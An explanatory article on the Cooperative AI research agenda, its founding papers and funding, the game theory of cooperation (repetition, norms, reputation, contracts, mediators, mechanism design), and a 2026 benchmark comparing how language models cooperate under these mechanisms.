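# Human cooperation institutions as the model for Cooperative AI

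## What the Cooperative AI agenda proposes and where it came from

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how people and machines can achieve joint gains, especially when their interests only partly agree. Its founders reason by analogy with human history. A person with no inherited tools and no community cannot achieve much. Humanity owes its success to cooperation on a growing scale, which people sustain through shared languages, norms, contracts and legal systems. AI systems increasingly act for people, for instance as drivers and personal assistants, so they too meet others whose goals differ from their own. The founders want to give AI systems the abilities and social structures that help humans cooperate.

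*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the agenda at length. Allan Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His seven co-authors (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Larson was also at the University of Waterloo. The group wrote a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper on 15 December 2020, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The second founding text, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", is a four-page comment published in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

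The 2020 paper defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a narrow definition because they feared that the term would otherwise come to mean the same thing as "trustworthy AI" or "beneficial AI". The definition is still broad enough to cover tools as well as agents. It includes translation software that lets two people make a deal and a machine that makes the deal for one of them.

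The founders did not expect the human model to apply to machines unchanged. Machines may exchange far more information than people can, follow the principles of rational choice more closely, and invent signals that no human can interpret. Mixing machines with people causes further problems. For example, self-driving cars that did well among other self-driving cars have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at an intersection.

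### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the agenda's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the first player's number first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
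|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| **First player defects** | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first loses 0.5 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting. The first player does better by defecting in both cases, and the second player faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

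Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Either player can gain another 0.5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A situation like this, where each party gains by not cooperating though all would be better off if all cooperated, is called a social dilemma.

Players have two reasons to defect in this game, which Clifton (2020) calls greed and fear in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda published some months before the DeepMind paper. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (1.5 instead of 1). Fear is what a player gains by defecting against another defector (0 instead of -0.5). Each comes to 0.5 here. Clifton's wider definition of social dilemma also includes games with only one of the two motives.

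The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games fall between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the other, and games of pure conflict (or zero-sum games), such as chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Only pure conflict leaves no room for cooperation, and it is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces.

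### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group the requirements for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They match these to games of increasing difficulty and illustrate all four with self-driving cars.

*Understanding* means taking adequate account of what others believe, want and are likely to do. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone needs to judge whether the pedestrian has noticed it. In some games, understanding is enough for the players to cooperate. One researcher might want to work with a colleague on a particular problem, while the colleague cares only about working together. If the colleague knows the researcher's preference, both will choose that problem. Otherwise they may choose different problems, and both will be worse off.

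*Communication* becomes necessary when players know each other's preferences but still cannot tell what the other will do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go after the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who settles for a hare gets 0. The game involves fear of hunting the stag alone but no greed, since a hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner. A hunter needs to be about 55% sure of the other to risk going after the stag, so two cautious hunters may both go home with hares. If one can say "stag" and be understood, the problem is solved, because a hunter who expects the other to join has no reason to lie. The driving equivalent is a car that spots debris and warns the cars behind it, precisely and in time.

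Talk helps less when greed is a motive. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. One can announce that they will go straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. *Commitment*, the ability to make a promise or threat that others have reason to believe, helps here. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other must swerve or crash. In the paper's traffic example, car A wants to cross several busy lanes, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Commitment can also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if it is conditional. If one player is bound to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

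*Institutions* are systems of beliefs, norms or rules that shape how members of a group interact, from the habit of driving on one side of the road to a constitution. For road traffic, Dafoe and colleagues have in mind congestion charges set with the help of AI, or a navigation app that directs a whole population of drivers to routes that leave them better off, while each driver still has reason to follow its advice. The first three capabilities are mainly skills of an individual, whereas building institutions more often falls to someone planning for a population, who can change the rules and incentives that individuals face.

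Repeating the game is the simplest such change. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a strategy called "grim trigger": cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. If each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, then with the payoffs above, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while cheating brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever γ is at least one third, so the players don't need much patience. They do need to meet again, however, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a nuclear war is fought only once. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

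### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Most work on making AI safe concerns the relation between a machine and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The principal's wishes have priority, and alignment research tries to make the machine pursue what the principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this "vertical" coordination. If alignment succeeds completely, the machine and its principal have a pure common interest, and little of the apparatus described above applies to them.

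The Cooperative AI agenda focuses mainly on "horizontal" coordination, where there are two or more principals and all of their preferences count. Two companies whose purchasing agents haggle over a price have a horizontal problem even if each agent serves its own company perfectly. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given and studies how they can still reach a good outcome. Its main subjects are therefore bargaining, trust and credible promises. Its proponents thought that alignment research, with its emphasis on control, had given these too little attention.

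Well-aligned AI agents can still fail to cooperate, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humanity cares only about that overall quality. The agents care about it too, but each also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10. If both choose 6, each scores 8, and dropping to 5 brings 9. The same incentive applies at every step down, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which makes the service worthless.

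A bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is not a small misalignment, but the result does not depend on that ratio. An agent gains by undercutting whenever the bonus exceeds two steps of the scale, so with enough steps, the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to humanity's and the service still collapses. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the same game can describe two perfectly aligned agents, each serving a different group of people whose aims conflict slightly. In that case the vertical problem is solved, and the horizontal problem alone ruins the outcome. The example proves that this can happen, but because the game was constructed to make that point, it cannot show how often real situations are like it.

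### The complaint about zero-sum games

By 2020, AI's most famous achievements in multiplayer games were victories in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues thought the field had its priorities wrong, and they looked for evidence in citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent situations into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then checked which kinds each discipline cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training systems by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

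The paper describes its keyword sorting as a rough proxy, and even 15% is a minority of the citations. The numbers therefore support a claim about relative emphasis, that machine learning researchers cited work on pure conflict several times as often as economists did. The researchers had a good reason for this focus. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, a computer can find it efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum expected result however the opponent plays. Mixed-motive games do not offer this combination. Some of the techniques also transfer, and a method from poker research later improved results in mixed-motive games. The objection is that an agent trained only on pure conflict has no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

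The paper also argues that timing matters, because cooperation depends heavily on vocabularies, precedents and protocols already in place, and a population of machines could settle early into bad ones that are hard to leave. The imbalance was already shrinking when the paper appeared, with more research on cooperative games such as Hanabi and on alliance politics. But in a related criticism, Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, still finds that AI research has largely focused on individual agents, and calls for institutional design to become a distinct subject within the field.

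### The *Nature* comment and Shah's assessment

The 2021 comment made the case to a wider scientific public. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science, in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the six authors began by observing that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. They believed that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so researchers had to work on it directly. They also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, economists and others who study cooperation.

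Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, summarised the comment and gave his opinion of it in the *Alignment Newsletter*. The comment distinguishes three kinds of cooperation. In AI–AI cooperation, machines deal with each other, as in Hanabi or the board game Diplomacy. In AI–human cooperation, a machine must understand the person it works with and, when there are several people, their norms and institutions too. In human–human cooperation, the AI system only helps people cooperate, as machine translation does for people without a common language.

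Shah thought each of these could lower the risk of catastrophe. Machines that are good at cooperating in general should be less likely to end up in conflicts, failed bargains and races to make threats first. Machines that are good at cooperating with humans should be easier to align with a principal and should get on better with everyone else. AI that promotes cooperation between others might help with biological risks, nuclear war and climate change. Shah was most optimistic about this third route, which seemed to offer the most room for improvement, and regarded the first two as almost special cases of it.

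Shah was less sure about the method. For cooperation between machines, the comment favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and each learns from its own rewards. The hope is that agents will develop cooperative skill if the environment rewards cooperation. Shah found this "plausible but not obvious", and suggested that it might work better to train a large language model on text first and then fine-tune it to be cooperative using human judgments.

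Part of Shah's suggestion has since become ordinary practice. Today's AI agents are mostly language models adapted to act, and much work on cooperation now starts from them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), for example, studies language-model agents that negotiate and carry out their own contracts. But Shah proposed training models to be cooperative. Giving contracts to existing models is a different approach, closer to what the 2020 paper called institutions.

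### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The *Nature* comment also announced a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*, it began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. In its summary of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI credits the 2020 paper with leading to the foundation's creation.

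The Cooperative AI Foundation's stated purpose is to back research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that serve everyone. Some of the same skills can be used to deceive and threaten, so the foundation tries to favour work that advances cooperation more than it advances deception and threats. The charity's trustees include Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Graepel, who wrote the *Nature* comment with two others, and Jesse Clifton, who wrote the January 2020 agenda and makes grants at Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's growth is good evidence that the agenda has attracted funding, but because the people behind the agenda also run the foundation, it is weaker evidence that outsiders find the agenda convincing.

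The Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants went largely to game theory and reinforcement learning. It gave $500,000 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer leads research on how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. It also gave $134,175 for a contest at NeurIPS 2023 that used Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations, to measure how well agents cooperate with partners they have never met. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams. Research on language models soon received a larger share, including $450,000 to study how they negotiate and $293,574 to study how norms emerge among self-interested agents. In July 2025 the foundation listed two more projects, an attempt to measure AI systems' capacity for coercion and an effort to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises.

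The foundation also pays for people to enter the field. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) lists 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants, 35% more than the year before. Fellows receive budgets for computing and conferences, and the highest-ranked can get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs. In September 2026 the foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive. Goebelbecker, who was due to start in October, had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

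The Cooperative AI Foundation's largest recent venture is a research funding call worth up to $10 million, which it opened on 11 June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder, which manages the call), Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm. Individual grants can be up to $1 million. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the foundation explains the call in terms close to the horizontal problem of 2020. It says that most groups of AI agents today work for a single principal, but agents that belong to different principals are beginning to share the same digital infrastructure, and making each model safe by itself will not make their interactions safe. Google DeepMind adds in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that most safety evaluations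 still examine models in isolation.

The call is for realistic test environments, a science of how large populations of agents behave, and ways to monitor such populations once they are in use. It also covers stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents from different owners would have to rely on. The partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

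## How norms, contracts, reputation and institutions are turned into designs for machines

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other player does. The human arrangements that sustain cooperation all remove that gain. Some make defectors worse off later, and others change the payoffs or let players make their choices depend on each other's.

### Repetition and reciprocity

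The simplest way to discourage defection is to have the players meet again. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. With the payoffs above, two such players can keep cooperating if γ, the weight each puts on the next round relative to the current one, is at least 1/3. This weight can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and is 1/2 for those in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a Northwestern University lecture handout.

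For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the players must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends at round 200, they will defect in that round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, read this argument in a textbook and doubted that real people would follow it through 200 rounds. According to his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, that doubt led to the best-known experiment on the subject.

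Around 1980 Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit-for-tat won again even though the entrants knew which program they had to beat. It never outscored an opponent, because that requires defecting more often than the opponent, which tit-for-tat never does. It won on total points by getting more cooperation from its partners than any other program. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once and forgave as soon as the other player cooperated.

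The main human case in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the "live and let live" system of the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches held their fire as long as the other side did. Axelrod takes the history from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had read diaries and letters from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. The truces happened, but they may not illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma. A post on the political science site Good Authority argues that Axelrod misapplied game theory here, and notes that Joanne Gowa had made the same point in a 1986 review. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side must gain by shooting, whatever the other does. If firing mainly endangers the soldier who fires, he has a reason other than reciprocity to hold fire.

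The tournaments have held up better, with some qualifications. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had designed their programs to work well with it and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, none of the original entries finished above 16th. Computers had learned eleven of the top 16 strategies through training. The new winners cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker players.

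Mistakes are also a problem, because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two keep punishing each other in turn. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, Borufsen's program came tenth and beat tit-for-tat. Axelrod's remedy is to add a little generosity, so that a player sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, or contrition, so that a player accepts punishment for its own mistake.

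Dafoe and colleagues cite tit-for-tat as a "subgame-perfect" equilibrium of the repeated game. This is stricter than ordinary equilibrium because following the strategy must be the best choice after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone followed it. This requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. With the 2020 paper's payoffs, tit-for-tat meets this requirement only if γ is exactly 1/3.

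To see why, suppose one player has just defected against a cooperator. Under tit-for-tat, the victim now defects while the offender cooperates, and they swap roles every round after that. The victim's payoffs alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, starting with 1.5, and are worth (1.5 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²). Letting the offence pass would restore cooperation and give the victim 1/(1 − γ). Retaliating is at least as good only if γ is 1/3 or less. But the original offender gets the same alternating payoffs, starting with the offence, so deterring it requires γ to be 1/3 or more. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) proves the general result that, if mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, the lone defector must get exactly 1/(1 − γ) and the lone cooperator −γ/(1 − γ).

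For more patient players, tit-for-tat is still an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Grim trigger passes the stricter test whenever γ is at least 1/3, because once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. The 2020 paper is right that repetition can support cooperation, but its example is poor. The difference matters for machines because a program with tit-for-tat built in will retaliate after any defection, while a patient agent that recalculates its best move each round would rather forgive, and a partner who foresees this can exploit it.

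Dafoe and colleagues conclude that designers can arrange for a game to repeat, or link it to other games. Governments do this when they negotiate trade within the World Trade Organization, where a country that breaks one agreement puts other agreements at risk.

### Conventions, norms and formal rules

A convention is a pattern that nobody wants to break as long as others keep to it, such as driving on one side of the road. Drivers settled on a side before any law required it. A norm covers cases where someone would gain by breaking the pattern, so the group backs it with informal rewards and punishments. With formal rules, particular people have the job of judging violations and enforcing the rules.

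In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sanction that lowers the defector's payoff by more than 0.5 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. If the group notices only half of all defections, the sanction has to exceed 1. But punishing people takes effort and can start a quarrel, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did it, which creates a second social dilemma.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, studied how communities share pastures, fisheries or irrigation channels. Many had managed for generations without a private owner or a distant government. Where these arrangements lasted, members or people answerable to them usually monitored the resource. They punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily, which is sensible if some first offences are mistakes. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517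 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of the money, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. The written rule shows how the villagers' shared expectations could turn into a formal institution.

How hard a group has to punish also depends on how many people already cooperate. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models a large population in which tit-for-tat competes with constant defection. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above a tipping point and dies out below it. With the paper's payoffs and no sanctions, the tipping point is (1 − γ)/2γ, which is half the population when γ is 0.5 but only about 6% when γ is 0.9. Kangas also finds that punishing defectors more harshly has sharply diminishing returns.

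Dafoe and colleagues describe both fixed and learned norms for machines. Designers can build constraints into agents beforehand, which reduces the need to negotiate later, or agents can learn to recognise and follow the norms of the group they join. File-sharing networks are an example of the first approach. Users began by refusing to share with people who shared nothing, and designers then wrote this practice into the software, which gives slower service to those who don't contribute. Learned norms are harder because an agent has to apply them to new partners and circumstances, and nobody yet understands well how mixed groups of people and machines would devise and enforce norms.

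### Reputation

Direct reciprocity fails when partners keep changing, because the victim of a defection may never meet the offender again. Reputation helps by letting later partners punish the offender instead. Dafoe and colleagues compare reputation to collateral, because it is valuable and its owner stands to lose it by cheating a stranger. Ratings on eBay and Amazon work this way, and reputation supported trade and lending long before them.

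The earlier calculation can be extended to show how many later partners a reputation system has to inform of a defection. Suppose a share q of later partners learn that a player has defected and defect in return, while the rest cooperate. A player who always defects gets 1.5 in the first round and an average of 1.5 × (1 − q) in each later round. Always cooperating is at least as good if γ × q is at least 1/3. If γ is 0.9, about 37% of later partners have to find out. If a player cares so little about the future that γ is below 1/3, always defecting is better even if every later partner finds out.

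A record of past defections can still mislead. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a first-order record, which lists what a player did, from higher-order information about the player's past partners, those partners' own past partners, and so on. If Ana's record contains one defection, she may have cheated an honest partner, or she may have punished a known cheat, which others should not hold against her. A first-order record makes the two look the same, so players who care about their reputation have a reason to cooperate with everyone, including cheats. Such players are "second-order free riders", who leave punishment to others. Higher-order information solves this in theory, but experiments suggest that people mostly rely on first-order records.

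Reputation systems for machines need to identify agents reliably, because an agent that can return under a new name has no reputation at stake. Dafoe and colleagues therefore include verifying agents' identities among the tasks for AI research, along with building better rating platforms and agents that are good at supporting them. They also suggest tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors, which could show what happened in an accident without anyone having to trust the car's owner.

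### Commitments and contracts

Reputation makes a promise believable by putting something at stake. Other commitment devices work on the promise directly, and Dafoe and colleagues sort them by who has to agree and whether the promise is conditional. An army that burns its boats makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment, as does a large firm that adopts a technical standard in the hope that others will follow. Such a commitment can settle a game of Chicken, but it backfires in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if one player is bound to cooperate no matter what, the other defects and gets a payoff of 1.5.

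The commitment that works there is a promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. People find it hard to make such a complicated promise binding on their own, so most conditional commitments are multilateral and take effect only when several parties consent. Legal contracts are the usual example. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact gets a similar result from separate promises. Each participating US state promises to give all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

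A contract can also change the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 0.6. The game then looks like this:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **First player defects** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating now earns 1 and defecting earns 0.9. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0.1 and defecting earns 0. Cooperating is better in both cases, as it is for any payment above 0.5. The payment counters greed by charging a lone defector and fear by compensating a lone cooperator. It only transfers wealth between the players, and nobody has to pay it if the contract works.

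Both players have to sign the contract, because if only the first promises to pay, the second can still defect against a cooperator and collect 1.5. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that letting each player unilaterally commit to any payments they like does not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. Later designs therefore often require everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect.

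Payments can also enable deals that the original game ruled out. Suppose one player can give up 1 so that a second player gains 10. A selfish player would refuse, but if the second player commits to paying 5 for it, the first gains 4 overall and the second gains 5. This assumes that one player's gain can be transferred to the other, which is usually true of money but may not be true of a family heirloom.

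People rely on courts to enforce contracts. Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to develop precise languages in which machines can write contracts, and to use smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), cryptography and secure hardware to enforce them without a central authority. But a program can only enforce terms it can check. It can release a payment when a file arrives, for example, but it is harder to specify that the work in the file must be good.

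### Mediators

A mediator is a trusted third party that players can let decide for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If the other player delegates, delegating brings 1, while staying out and defecting brings 0. If the other player stays out, delegating brings the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out, and is sometimes better.

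The mediator has no power over anyone who doesn't use it. It provides the conditional promise that players find hard to make alone, and it works only if they know its plan in advance and trust it to follow through. Tewolde and colleagues compare it to a navigation system that coordinates the routes of the drivers who use it, while other drivers choose their own. The 2020 paper expresses hope that AI systems could themselves serve as trustworthy mediators.

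Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers most of the arrangements described so far. If a game has an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome, mediators and contracts can each make the better outcome's payoffs achievable in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation with higher-order records can each do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. In the social dilemmas they study, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, so a sound design can still fail if nobody expects it to work.

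### Voting, auctions and mechanism design

A central authority can change the rules for everybody, including people who would rather stay out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine above 0.5 for defecting is enough to make cooperation the better choice. But the authority usually does not know what people want, and they may have reasons to mislead it.

Voting is the most familiar way to find out what a group prefers, but it has a well-known limit. Suppose three agents rank three plans, and the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no plan beats both of the others. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule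 must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people compare those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

This obstacle is logical, so faster computers cannot remove it, but knowing more about the agents' preferences helps. If agents are choosing a room temperature, and each is happier the closer the temperature is to their ideal, the authority can ask for everyone's ideal and pick the middle one. An agent who wants the room warmer than that gains nothing by exaggerating, because raising an answer that is already above the middle does not change the middle.

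Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules that give self-interested people reason to tell the truth and reach a good result. Its classic success is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three delivery drones bid for a landing slot that is worth 10, 8 and 5 to their owners. If each bids its true value, the first wins and pays 8. Bidding less than 10 would not have lowered the price it paid and might have lost it the slot. Bidding more than 10 would only have risked paying more than the slot is worth. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding its true value, provided that the bidders can pay in money and act separately.

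Researchers have already treated the routing of robots as an auction in which the robots bid for paths that don't collide. Dafoe and colleagues also propose having AI design institutions. People would state what an institution should achieve, and a learning system would search for the rules. They expect that these rules could work better than human designs but would be hard to understand or prove correct. That may be a serious drawback for institutions that govern people. They suggest that growing distrust of elections shows how much voters value a simple and transparent procedure, apart from the results it produces.

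### The argument from evolution

These proposals rest on the claim that new cooperative structures were involved each time smaller units combined into larger ones in the history of life. Simple cells combined into more complex ones, single cells into bodies, and individual animals into colonies and societies. Biologists call these steps "major transitions". Human groups grew from tribes to cities and states, and then to a global economy. *Cooperation*, a teaching script by the Cultural Evolution Society, makes the same claim about both the biological and the human steps.

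Dafoe and colleagues argue that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones in this history. They offer this pattern as evidence for their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. If that is also true of machines, giving many AI systems better cooperative skills should on balance favour larger and more inclusive cooperation, even if some of them misuse those skills.

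The history is better evidence that cooperation can grow in scale than that it benefits everyone. A body thrives partly by stopping its cells from multiplying freely, and a powerful state can be a bad place to live. We also mainly see the structures that survived. The 2020 paper adds that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. It suggests that AI agents might likewise learn to cooperate best in teams that compete hard against other teams, but warns that such training could also make them better at coercion.

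## Whether these arrangements work among AI agents

The case for Cooperative AI is an argument by analogy. Repetition, norms, reputation, contracts and institutions made large-scale human cooperation possible. They did so through features that AI agents share, such as remembering past dealings and responding to incentives, so they should work for AI agents too. The history in the previous section supports the claim about human cooperation reasonably well. Most of the doubt is about whether these arrangements worked through features that AI agents share.

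Some of the differences between people and machines that Dafoe and colleagues conceded in 2020 might help these arrangements work among AI agents. Agents that communicate quickly and weigh incentives correctly should find it easier to agree on a contract and see why they should keep it. But if agents invent signals that people cannot read, a court or regulator will struggle to check what they agreed to.

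A deeper difference, according to Törnberg, is that an agent's owner can copy, reconfigure or replace it. A prison sentence falls on the person who committed the offence, but if a marketplace bans an agent, its owner can start an identical one under a new name. This weakens reputation and punishment, but it matters less for a contract that moves the money automatically. The second premise may therefore hold for some arrangements and fail for others.

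### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and left out the names of the games so that models could not recall the textbook answer. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

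One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so each contributor gets back only half of what they put in. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who quadruples it and either shares the proceeds or keeps them.

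Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw the results of the last three rounds, either for the partner alone or also for the partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the software carried out the winning design. The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

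| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not run |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not run |
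| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in only about a fifth of the public goods games.

These differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation. For each mechanism, the proof uses a form of grim trigger, in which everyone follows the cooperative plan and any departure sends the group back to the bad equilibrium. The experiment's settings made this threat strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating a cooperator gains 1 point, but if partners respond by defecting for the next three rounds, the cheater can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51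 points, or almost 2.

But the theorem doesn't establish whether players will find the cooperative equilibrium. For reputation, it also assumes that players can see complete histories. If the record covers only three rounds, the theorem guarantees just a Nash equilibrium, which can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Reputation worked poorly even though no player in CoopEval could change its name or falsify its record. The models used the records to punish, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, so a good record brought little benefit. Adding the records of earlier partners, which should help in theory, made the results worse.

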